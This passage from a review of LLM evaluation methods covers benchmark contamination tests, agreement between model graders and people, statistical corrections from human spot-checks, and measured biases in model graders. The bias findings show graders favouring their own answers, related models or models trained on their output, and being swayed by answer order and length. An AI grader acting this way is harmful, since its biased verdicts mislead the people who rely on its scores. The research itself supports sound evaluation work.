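All six models were more accurate on the flagged claims, and the difference was significant for four. This comparison is better than one between old and new claims because the flagged and unflagged claims come from the same months and sources. However, claims about settled facts may also be easier to check on the web, so prior knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

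He and colleagues also report that contamination changed the ranking of the models, but each model had its own set of flagged claims, so the rankings compare scores on different items. On the 154 claims that were clean for all six models, DeepSeek-V3.2 came first with 55.9% on a measure that gives each type of verdict equal weight, and GPT-5.2 came second with 51.7%, though with so few claims that gap could easily be due to chance.

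### Scoring models on new text without questions

Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, dispense with questions and answers. They measure how well a model predicts newly published text, including news, fiction, scientific papers and computer code. A model that gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next could be used to store the text in fewer bits. The score is the compression rate, the size of the compressed text as a percentage of the original:

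compression rate = 100 × [−Σₜ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)] / 8n,

where xₜ is token t and n is the length of the text in bytes, each of which is eight bits. Lower is better. On 7,000 samples collected in July 2026, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma-4 had the best average of 80 models, at 6.00%. Falcon-H1, with half a billion parameters, reached 9.88%.

Models that compressed technical text better also tended to score higher on MMLU (rank correlation −0.88), which is some evidence that MMLU does not rank these models arbitrarily. But larger models do better on both measures, and size alone accounts for about 92% of the variation in compression, so the correlation is weak evidence that MMLU scores are free of contamination.

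Tan and colleagues warn that a model may have been trained on a text even if the text has a recent date. Information about publication dates and training cut-offs may be incomplete, and the training data may include a copy of the same content from elsewhere. A new program, for example, may include code that has been online for years. The test also needs regular updates because developers may train new models on its samples. It works only on base models, which haven't yet been trained to follow instructions, and it needs their token probabilities. These requirements exclude most commercial models.

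### Statistical tests for traces of exposure

Other tests look for signs that a model has seen a particular benchmark, without needing a new set of items. The three main ones require different kinds of access:

| Test | Access needed | Contamination it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | The training text, or a web search as a substitute | Paraphrases, translations, and private copies that a web search can't find |
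| Guessing a masked answer option | The ability to send prompts and read replies | Items whose wrong options the model has forgotten or never saw |
| Preference for the original item order | Token probabilities, and the items in their published order | Items that the developer shuffled, reworded or used only a few at a time |

A text overlap test looks for long runs of words that appear in both a test item and the training text. Reddy and Karmakar did not have the models' training text, so they searched the web for 513 MMLU questions instead. They flagged a question if the search results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences, which was true of 13.8% of the questions. That share of the test was easy to find online, but a model may never have trained on those pages. The researchers also estimate that exposure raised scores by about 4 points,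 but they calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the share of flagged questions and a fixed factor of 0.4, rather than by measuring a gain.

In the masked-option test, the tester hides one wrong option and asks the model to fill it in. A model that has never seen the question should rarely reproduce the exact wording. On average, the six models in Reddy and Karmakar's study reproduced it exactly 14% of the time and matched at least half of the words 46% of the time. The paper's headline figure of 72.5% also counts questions for which the model guessed a missing word in the question itself, which it can often do from ordinary knowledge of language.

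Some options are easy to guess too. If the spoon question showed "conduction", "radiation" and "evaporation", many people who had never seen it would suggest "convection" as the fourth option. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) generated new questions in machine learning and finance and used them to give the masked-option test to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models still guessed some of the hidden options correctly, though far fewer than on three older benchmarks. Islam and colleagues suspect that patterns in the options made the hidden ones guessable. A tester therefore needs to compare results with those on new items of the same kind before treating correct guesses as evidence of exposure.

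The item-order test works because a benchmark's file usually lists its items in an arbitrary order. A model that was not trained on the file should not assign that order a higher probability than any other. The tester joins the items into one long text, calculates the probability the model assigns to it, and repeats this with the items shuffled. Without exposure to the file, the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of being more probable than all of 99 random shuffles. The test therefore has a clear false-alarm rate, which the other two tests lack, but it fails if the file has a natural order, such as from easy to hard.

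All three tests check for exposure before the test begins, but an agent with web access can also find published answers while taking the test.

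## How model graders compare with human graders, and how to spot-check them

A test that no model has seen still gives wrong scores if the grader marks badly. Yu and colleagues compared Skill-Mix's two model graders with five people, all doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers working on language models. The people and the models used the same grading prompt to mark five answers by GPT-4. Each answer had to combine four skills and could earn seven points, for a total of 35.

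For each point, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the five human marks, a measure of how far the marks spread around their average. It averaged 0.261, about what would result if one person in five dissented on 60% of the points and everyone agreed on the rest. GPT-4's marks differed from the human mean by 0.257 on average, and LLaMA-2-70B-Chat's by 0.268. If the human mean is correct, people and models made errors of about the same size.

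The test is too small to show which grader is better, since the gap between the two models adds up to only 0.4 of a point over all 35. On the full set of items, the two graders differed widely. Falcon-180B-Chat, which is related to neither grader, got full marks on 30% of its three-skill combinations from LLaMA-2 and on none from GPT-4. The small test may have missed this difference because it used only answers from the strongest model, and a lenient grader makes few mistakes on good answers, which deserve most of the points it gives.

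Human graders were stricter than model graders on one criterion, whether the answer made sense. The models gave this point to more than 90% of answers. People gave it less often, probably because the final answers were shortened versions of the first attempts. The models' leniency raises the share of answers that get full marks.

### Larger comparisons

Researchers who defend model graders often cite MT-Bench, a 2023 set of open-ended questions for chatbots. In the original study, GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other, according to *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026). But the graders were choosing the better of two answers from the chatbots of the time, which is a different task from marking one answer against a rubric.

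*Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (Borges, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on ordinary marking. Twenty-eight graders from 11 courses at EPFL, a Swiss university, marked 933 answers that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written to open questions. GPT-4 marked answers to the same questions with access to the official solution. The human graders and GPT-4 both used four grades, from "wrong answer" (0) to "correct" (100). The models that wrote the answers had been given two kinds of prompt, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and one asking the model to check its first answer.

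| Answers | Average human grade | Average GPT-4 grade | Identical grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, step by step | 63.5 | 70.9 | 44.8% |
| GPT-4, self-checking | 68.3 | 67.7 | 43.2% |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 57.7 | 60.2 | 35.8% |
| GPT-3.5, self-checking | 56.7 | 58.4 | 34.4% |

The averages are close in three of the four rows, but GPT-4 and the human graders gave the same grade to fewer than half of the answers. GPT-4 overused the two middle grades and rarely called an answer wrong, so its errors partly cancelled out in the averages. They did not cancel out in some courses, such as software engineering, where GPT-4 gave its own step-by-step answers an average of 85.9 and the human graders gave them 62.2.

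People and GPT-4 also ranked the first two rows in opposite orders. People preferred GPT-4's self-checking answers by about 5 points, while GPT-4 preferred its step-by-step answers by about 3. Given the margins of error, this could be due to chance, but a tester who had seen only GPT-4's grades would have picked the step-by-step prompt.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two graders who hand out marks at random will still agree some of the time, and they will agree most of the time if one mark is much more common than the other. Suppose people give the point for making sense to 90% of answers and a model gives it to all of them. They agree on 90% of the answers, though the model has not picked out a single bad one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

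κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept its own proportion of each mark but assigned the marks at random. In the example both shares are 90%, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

Correcting for chance agreement widens the gap between the model grader and human reviewers in *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of open questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. The grader agreed with one of two human reviewers on 89.5% of 200 rubric points, while the reviewers agreed with each other on 94.5%. Chance alone would produce agreement on about two-thirds of the points. Kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.69 for the grader and that reviewer, and 0.82 for the two reviewers. When the grader was wrong, it had usually awarded a point that people refused.

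Three other validations report kappa in the same way. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) covers undesirable behaviour by AI systems, and *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) covers conversations that test conflict resolution and project management. The largest is *FinResearchBench II* (2026), in which three experts and three models judged 4,052 rubric items on financial reports.

| Validation | Kappa between two people | Kappa between a model and a person |
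|---|---|---|
| *BLUEX v2* | 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.69 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| *FinResearchBench II* | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* | 0.45 to 0.64 | Similar |

Outside the Brazilian exams, the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. That is a modest standard when people disagree a lot. The experts who rated conversations reached only moderate agreement, even after several rounds of practice, so their ratings are uncertain.

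On the financial reports, the majority verdict of the three models matched the experts' majority on 90.4% of items, with a kappa of 0.81. The experts split on 60% of the items where the models disagreed and about 17% of those where the models were unanimous. A tester with a small budget could have people start with the items where the models disagree, but couldn't use those items alone to correct the overall score, because they are not a random sample.

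On scales with several grades, even people often disagree on the exact grade. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports that pairs of human markers gave the same mark on a five-point scale 51% of the time and were within one point of each other 79% of the time. A weighted kappa accounts for how far apart the marks are by penalising a near miss less than a large disagreement. The low exact agreement at EPFL is therefore less bad than it looks, but such grades are still a poor basis for comparing two models that differ by a few points.

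### How an accurate grader can produce a wrong ranking

Suppose a grader has no answer key for 100 yes-or-no questions, so it answers each question itself and passes a model's answer if the two match. The grader is right on 80 questions. Model A is right on those 80 and 5 others, and model B is right on those 80 and 10 others.

The grader fails those extra correct answers and passes every answer that repeats its own mistake. It therefore gives A a score of 95, when the true score is 85, and B its true score of 90. A, the weaker model, ranks first even though 80% of the grader's verdicts on each model are correct.

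Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that on yes-or-no questions, a grader reverses the whole ranking if the models it marks all get right every question that the grader gets right. They also tested real models on MMLU, which has four-option questions. Llama-3 70B answers 79% of these correctly, but using its answers as the key put the ten leading models badly out of order.

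A grader that judges a share r of answers correctly can overstate one model's score by as much as 1 − r and understate another's by the same amount. Without further information, a tester can rely only on differences greater than 2(1 − r), which is 20 points for a grader that is correct 90% of the time. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so the grader would have to be correct more than 99% of the time to rank them reliably. This is the worst case, and errors that affect every model equally leave the ranking unchanged.

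Marking with a rubric or a reference solution is usually easier than answering unaided, so most graders should do better than these examples suggest. But Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) point out in *JUDGEBENCH* that grading gets harder as the answers improve. Fiedler (2026) reports in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the model graders tested in *JUDGEBENCH* ranged in accuracy from near chance to around 80%.

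### What makes a grader more reliable

Skill-Mix divides the marking into separate points, and a program adds them up. *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (Hughes and Alexander, 2026) took this approach further. Two people first marked 40 student projects on a rubric with 17 categories and 45 points. When they disagreed, they discussed it and added detail to the rubric. The model grader then marked one category per request. Each request contained only the relevant part of the project, a description of what earned each mark, and an instruction to choose the lower mark when in doubt. The grader returned a number and a short comment, which a human checker could verify.

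The grader's totals came within 10% of the human graders' totals. But Hughes and Alexander had adjusted the prompts using some of these projects, so the grader may match human graders less closely on new work.

Model graders do not necessarily measure more precisely on a finer scale. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* describes an earlier benchmark, ELITR-Bench, in which GPT-4 marked answers out of ten. Compared with human scores, its marks fell into only three distinguishable groups: 1 to 2, 3 to 5, and 6 to 10. A rubric made of yes-or-no points, like Skill-Mix's, therefore probably loses little precision.

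Grading an answer several times and taking the majority vote reduces random mistakes but not consistent ones. If a grader is wrong 10% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the majority of three grades is wrong 2.8% of the time.

Hughes and Alexander's results include both kinds of error. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 each marked the 40 student projects three times, their totals typically varied by less than one point between rounds. But Claude averaged 25.4 points and GPT-5.2 20.3, a gap that more rounds would not close. The two ranked the projects similarly (correlation 0.85), so either could help compare projects, but they would disagree about which ones reached a fixed pass mark. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small graders gave highly repeatable marks that correlated only weakly with people's. It also cites evidence that a panel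 of small models from different families can follow human marks better than one large model.

A few marked examples can help a grader as much as a longer rubric. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) tests graders that rate how relevant a passage is to a search topic. In its main system, a language model writes a program that rates the passages. Adding sixteen human-marked passages per topic raised agreement with people by 0.10 to 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and more than half of the gain came from the first four passages, one for each grade. The examples probably help because written guidelines leave unclear where one grade ends and the next begins.

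### Correcting a score with a spot-check

Even a well-designed grader makes mistakes, but people can estimate how many by re-marking a sample. Suppose a grader passes 600 of 1,000 answers. People re-mark 100 of the passes, chosen at random, and find that 10 should have failed. They also re-mark 100 of the fails and find that 5 should have passed. The corrected success rate is

0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56, or 56%.

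The uncertainty from the spot-check alone, expressed as a standard error, is

√(0.6² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 100 + 0.4² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 100) = 0.02, or 2 points.

Including random variation in which 1,000 items the test drew raises the standard error to about 2.4 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 51% to 61%. If people had marked 200 random answers and ignored the grader, the standard error would have been 3.5 points. The grader therefore makes the estimate more precise here, although the raw score it gave, 60%, was too high.

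Human checkers should re-mark both passes and fails, preferably without seeing the grader's marks. Checking only the passes would have lowered the score to 54% and missed the good answers the grader had marked as fails.

A spot-check should also cover the verdict that enters the final score. If a grader correctly awards each deserved point in a Skill-Mix answer 95% of the time, independently, then at k = 5, where there are eight points to earn, it gives full marks to only 66% of the answers that deserve them. The best-of-three rule, in contrast, makes wrong passes more likely. If the grader wrongly gives full marks to 5% of faulty answers, a combination with three faulty answers has about a 14% chance of passing. A Skill-Mix spot-check should therefore cover all three answers to a combination.

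All of this assumes that the human grader is right. The five researchers in the Skill-Mix test often disagreed, so a spot-check by one person would adjust the score to that person's standards. Two graders who settle their differences give a better reference, but this takes twice the work.

Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023, is a general method for combining a small set of human marks with a large set of model marks. For N answers marked only by the model and n random answers marked by both, the estimate is

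(1/N) · Σ model mark + (1/n) · Σ (human mark − model mark).

The first term is the raw score, and the second is the average correction. If the model passes 60% of the answers, and people pass 4 percentage points fewer than the model on the shared sample, the estimate is again 56%. A later version of the method gives the model's marks less weight when they don't follow the human marks closely. If the grader is useless, the weight falls to zero and the estimate is the human average.

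Most versions of the method assume that testers pick the answers for human marking at random or by a plan fixed in advance. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends it to rankings in which earlier votes influence which two models people compare next.

### Why each model needs its own spot-check

It is tempting to spot-check one model and apply the result to the others. But the share of passes that are wrong depends on how many bad answers a model writes, as well as on the grader. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use two other quantities: q₁, the share of right answers that the grader passes, and q₀, the share of wrong answers that it fails. The corrected rate is then

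(pass rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In the example, q₁ is about 0.96 and q₀ about 0.86, and the formula gives 56% as before. Now suppose the grader passes 80% of a second model's answers. Reusing the first model's shares of wrong passes and wrong fails gives 73%, while the formula gives 80%. The formula is right if q₁ and q₀, the grader's rates of recognising right and wrong answers, are the same for both models.

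The formula's denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts don't depend on quality. Gaps between models shrink by this factor, so with a J of 0.6, a true gap of ten points appears as six in the raw scores. Correcting the scores restores the gap but also magnifies any error in the estimates of q₀ and q₁.

Fiedler tested whether a grader's J stays the same across the models it grades, using questions with known answers from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma 4 31B graded answers by two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its J was 0.64 for one model and 0.67 for the other in mathematics, but 0.18 and 0.53 in biology. A second grader had a similar gap in biology. When J differs this much, applying the same correction to both models can be worse than applying none. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, the shared correction ranked the weaker model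 ahead with high confidence.

One possible cause of these differences is that a model grader favours models related to it. Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model before sharing a correction, but this requires some of the human marking that sharing was meant to avoid.

### How much human marking a grader can save

Dorner and colleagues calculated how much a model grader can reduce the need for human marks. Let ρ be the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true ones. However many answers the grader marks, each human mark can do the work of at most

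1 / (1 − ρ²)

human marks used alone. In the 1,000-answer example this limit is about 3.4. The grader there was right on 92% of answers, while the model being tested succeeded on only 56%.

When the grader's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the model's success rate, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so each human mark is worth at most two. If the same 92% grader marks a model that succeeds 92% of the time, and the grader's mistakes are split evenly between good and bad answers, it fails 8% of the answers, and half of those are good. Each human mark is then worth only about 1.3.

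In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that the best possible gain stayed below a factor of two, and often well below it, except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Letting a grader express its confidence as a probability helped a little, but the limit still held for stronger models. *The RAT* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to grade a system that searches documents before answering, but the grader passed so many wrong answers that its marks added little to 200 human ones. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that results with correction methods vary between datasets, although on average both methods it tested beat a small set of expert labels alone.

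The limit applies only to estimates that are correct on average and to human marks from a random sample. Choosing the sample more cleverly can help, but Dorner and colleagues found that this rarely more than doubled the value of human marks at the frontier either. Most importantly, the limit assumes that grading is about as hard as doing the task. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model it marks, the limit rises from two to four. Yu and colleagues can therefore reply that Skill-Mix is easier to grade than to take. A specialised grader with plenty of training examples might also escape the limit.

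Another response is to use several graders. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that human marks usually help more when testers use them to calibrate a whole panel of imperfect graders than when they use them to pick the most accurate ones. This gets more from a fixed number of human marks, but the limit still applies to any set of marks that a tester combines into a single pass or fail.

In Skill-Mix, a model grader saves the most human work when the number of skills, k, is set so that the tested model succeeds on about half of the combinations. Suppose a grader agrees with humans 90% of the time and its mistakes are split evenly between false passes and false failures. If the tested model succeeds half the time, each human mark combined with the grader's marks is worth up to 2.8 human marks alone. If the model succeeds 12% of the time, as GPT-4 did at k = 5 under the strictest rules,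 the figure is 1.4. Swapping "right" and "wrong" leaves the correlation between the grader's marks and the human marks unchanged, so the limit of two also applies when a model's failure rate is at least as high as the grader's agreement rate.

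## Experiments on bias in model graders

A grader's mistakes distort a ranking most when they favour particular models. Researchers isolate this bias in two ways. They can have several graders score the same answers, to see whether any grader gives its own answers, or those of related models, higher scores than the others do. They can also use a single grader and change one feature of the answer, such as its length or whether it comes first.

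### The same models under two graders

Yu and colleagues graded Skill-Mix with both GPT-4 and LLaMA-2-70B-Chat. These are some of the full-mark rates:

| Model tested | k = 2, GPT-4 grading | k = 2, LLaMA-2 grading | k = 3, GPT-4 grading | k = 3, LLaMA-2 grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | .05 | .53 | .00 | .33 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | .22 | .63 | .05 | .33 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | .28 | .90 | .02 | .47 |
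| Mistral-7B-Instruct | .05 | .53 | .00 | .17 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | .16 | .60 | .02 | .37 |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | .27 | .53 | .00 | .30 |

LLaMA-2-70B-Chat's rate at k = 2 was .28 when GPT-4 graded it and .90 when it graded itself. Most of that increase comes from LLaMA-2's general leniency as a grader. Mistral, Qwen and Falcon, which are related to neither grader, also had higher rates under LLaMA-2, by an average of 39 points at k = 2 and 27 at k = 3. The three LLaMA-2 models gained 50 and 35 points. The extra 11 and 8 points are a rough estimate of LLaMA-2's bias toward its own family.

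Even this remainder is uncertain, because GPT-4 graded 100 combinations for most models and LLaMA-2 graded only 30. At k = 3, the LLaMA-2 grader gave LLaMA-2-7B twice the success rate of Mistral-7B, while GPT-4 gave both zero. The difference is weak evidence of favouritism, because it comes from ten successes versus five, and the two models tied at k = 2. The published rates are consistent with Yu and colleagues' report of family bias but are too noisy to establish it.

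### Are a model's own answers simply better?

A strong model may give its own answers high marks because they deserve them. Early studies of self-preference, a grader's bias towards its own answers, often did not rule this out. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and two co-authors reported that models which were better at recognising their own news summaries also favoured them more. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) points out that this study compared a grader's marks for its own texts with its marks for other models' texts, so a real difference in quality would also have looked like bias.

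Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show in *Who Judges Matters* that this comparison can be misleading. They had graders from four families of free models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) choose between pairs of answers to 194 prompts, which produced 9,312 verdicts. Graders judged answers from related models, but never their own. By this comparison, the Qwen grader favoured its own family by 16 points and the Yi grader showed no bias. But these figures mostly reflected how good each family's answers were (correlation 0.95).

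The researchers then kept each family's answers fixed and compared the graders. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the time with the Qwen grader and 54.4% with the other three. Yi's won 49.7% with the Yi grader and 42.1% with the others. A grader from the same family therefore raised the win rate by 7.6 percentage points for both Qwen and Yi, compared with 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. The effect remained when the researchers used human verdicts to control for answer quality, though the two people whose verdicts they used agreed on only two-thirds of the items.

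Spiliopoulou and colleagues separated the possible causes with a regression. They collected 5,364 answers from nine models, had three people mark each one, and fitted, in simplified form,

grader's mark = leniency + β × human mark + γ (if the answer is its own) + λ (if a related model wrote it).

Here β measures how closely the grader follows human scores, γ is self-preference and λ is family bias. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. GPT and Claude graders also favoured other models from their own family, but Llama and Mistral graders did not. The effects were around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is small but about the size of the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The method depends on accurate human scores. If they are noisy, γ includes some real difference in quality, which then looks like bias.

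*Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses a simpler correction: it subtracts a trusted "gold" mark from the mark the grader gives its own answer. This removes the effect of the answer's quality, but a grader that marks every answer generously would still appear to favour its own.

### When the grader can't tell which answer is right

Experiments that control for answer quality can still overstate self-preference. Suppose a model gets a maths problem wrong and then has to choose between its own answer and a correct one. If it couldn't solve the problem, it may not be able to judge the answers either, and it will often choose the wrong one regardless of who wrote it.

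Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control to the measurement of self-preference, a grader's tendency to favor its own answers. In cases where the grader's own answer was the worse of two, they replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse, and measured how much less often the grader chose the replacement. Across 37,448 comparisons based on four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the reported self-preference remained.

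The bias disappeared in the news summaries that Panickssery et al. had studied. On one of the two collections, GPT-4 gave its own weaker summary a 47% chance of winning, 23 points lower than the chance it gave other models' weaker summaries. Some larger models still showed a clear bias. Llama-3.3-70B chose its own wrong answers to MMLU questions 65% of the time, 23 points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers.

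This control may remove too much, because if related models wrote some of the replacement answers, subtracting the grader's support for those answers also subtracts its bias toward its own model family. The experiment still shows that much of what researchers had called self-preference was ordinary bad judgment, and the remedy for that is a more capable grader rather than an unrelated one.

### Measurements on graders from 2026

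Newer models have not outgrown self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen and included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each then ranked all eight answers to every question, without names and in random order. For each answer, the researchers calculated

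bias = average rank from the other seven graders − rank from the model that wrote it.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places in the ranking. Moving up one place means beating one more of seven rivals, so this equals about 17 percentage points in head-to-head win rate. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was about half as large. Showing the graders which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias, so hiding the names does not fix it.

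The result seems to conflict with the small remainder that Roytburg and colleagues found, but the tasks were different. Many of their items had a definite correct answer, whereas medical advice can be good in several ways. A model that favors thorough answers will write them and rank them highly. Without doctors' rankings, nobody can tell whether that model's standard is better than that of the other seven. Either way, the choice of grader affects which model comes first.

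*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of graders, includes human verdicts. It measures how much more often a grader prefers a related model than people do, then subtracts the same figure for six control graders. GPT-5 favoured the older GPT-4o-mini by 5.3 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10 points.

*GAUGE* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as graders of AI agents that carry out tasks for simulated users. Claude Opus 4.8 gave higher marks overall, and the gap between the two graders was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for other agents on a seven-point scale. The graders still ranked the agents in nearly the same order (correlation 0.92), because the differences between agents were larger than this bias.

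Other recent benchmarks found little or no bias. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests how models handle risks to children, reports no strong sign that its graders favored models from their own families. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 grade explanations of how parts of a neural network work. On one measure, Gemini's lead over GPT-5.4 was 12 points when GPT-5.4 graded and 23 when Gemini did, which is what family bias would produce. On the other, GPT-5.4 gave itself slightly lower scores than Gemini gave it. Bias was a side check in both benchmarks, so they could have missed an effect of a few points. The bias evidently varies, so testers need to measure it on their own task.

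### Graders that helped to train the models

A grader can also favour a model that learned from it. Developers often train a small model on a larger model's answers, and may later use the larger model to grade the small one. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named this problem after data leakage, although it can occur without any test items leaking.

They collected answers to 30,000 prompts from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set. The copies then competed in pairs on two benchmarks, with their "teachers" as graders. For each copy, the researchers compared W, its win rate with its own teacher as grader, with the average W̄ of the win rates from both teachers:

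leakage score = (W − W̄) / W̄, averaged over the two copies.

If each copy wins 60% of the time when its own teacher grades and 40% when the other copy's teacher does, the score is 20%. The pair trained by GPT-4o and Gemini scored 23.6%, the pair trained by Llama and Gemini 16.4%, and the pair trained by GPT-4o and Llama about zero. The graders in that last pair could still have been biased, because the score measures only differences between the two teachers and would miss the bias if both favoured both copies equally.

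The closer the relation, the stronger the effect. These are the results for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair with different graders or training methods:

| Relation between grader and training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The grader wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| A different model of the same series grades | 8.9% |
| A model of an older series from the same developer grades | 2.8% |
| The teacher only chose between pairs of answers during training | 5.2% |
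| The model saw four of the teacher's answers in its prompt, with no training | −2.7% |

Mixing answers from people or other models into the training data reduced the bias in proportion, with no threshold below which it disappeared. The graders were little better than chance at recognising their student models' writing, but a small classifier trained for the task identified the right student model 82% of the time. In a rerun with a newer Gemini model, having another model rewrite the answers to remove their style cut the bias score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. About half of the bias in that pair therefore seems to come from style. The bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

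Skill-Mix may contain an example of a grader favoring a model trained on answers from the grader's own family. When asked its name, Xwin-LM-70B replied that it was ChatGPT, which suggests that its developers trained it on OpenAI models' answers. GPT-4 placed Xwin well above LLaMA-2-70B-Chat at k = 2, while the LLaMA-2 grader put it slightly below. GPT-4 may have been biased, but Xwin may also have been better, and the LLaMA-2 ranking is not a reliable check because that grader was judging its own answers. Outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so this kind of bias is harder to rule out than bias toward models that share the grader's brand name.

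### Similar models, similar mistakes

A grader can favour a model from another company because the two make the same mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this with nine graders and a large set of models on 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each grader. Their similarity measure, which resembles Cohen's kappa, counts how often two models chose the same option beyond what their accuracy would predict. The graders then marked the free-text answers without an answer key.

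Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Across all graders, marks rose with the similarity between the grader and the model being graded (average correlation 0.84). Much of this was because accurate models tend to resemble each other, but after controlling for accuracy the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65.

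The lack of an answer key explains part of this result, because a grader without one passes answers that repeat its own mistakes. A correct reference answer should reduce this effect, but Skill-Mix has none.

Familiar wording may also contribute to graders' bias toward related models. Awuni and colleagues calculated the probability each grader assigned to the texts it compared. Answers from related models were about twice as predictable per token as other models' answers. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. The reduction doesn't prove that familiarity causes the bias, because the same qualities may make a text both predictable to a grader and more likely to be preferred.

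### Order and length

When a grader compares two answers, the order of the answers can matter more than who wrote them. In the same experiment, the graders chose the first answer 78% of the time. Swapping the two answers reversed 55.4% of verdicts overall, with rates ranging from 42.1% for Qwen to 78.8% for Gemma.

Indecision alone can't explain a rate that high. If a grader picks the answer it considers better with probability p each time, independently, its two verdicts will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. If it ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q, they will disagree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Gemma's rate corresponds to a q of about 0.88, so a single verdict from Gemma mostly reflected the order of the answers.

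The usual way to cancel the effect of answer order is to ask the grader twice, with the order swapped, and count a reversal as a tie. This discards more than half of the verdicts and hides other biases. The average family effect was 6.7 points when reversals counted as ties, but 21 points on the pairs where the verdict stayed the same. Those pairs are not a fair sample, so 21 points is no better an estimate, but a low family bias is weak evidence of fairness when the grader often reverses its verdicts. Skill-Mix avoids this problem by grading one answer at a time.

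Graders also tend to give longer answers higher marks, which is fair when the extra length is useful. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that this link practically disappeared once they accounted for human marks, because people also preferred the longer answers. Correcting for length barely changed their estimates of self-preference and family bias. It can also penalise answers that are long for good reason.

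Length can still mislead a grader badly. Ansari and colleagues describe an earlier medical experiment in which long answers still got high marks when researchers paired them with unrelated questions. More generally, a model can get marks without doing the task. Skill-Mix limits the number of sentences in an answer, which leaves little room for padding.

### Panels and outside graders

Instructions do little to remove bias. Li and colleagues tried several remedies on human-marked comparisons between models trained on GPT-4's output and other models. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose the model trained on its output than wrongly rejected it. The gap was 17.8 points at first and 18.3 after they changed the prompt to counter the bias. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 15.6, and paraphrasing the answers raised it to 18.7. Only calibration on a separate set of examples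 reduced it substantially, to 7.3.

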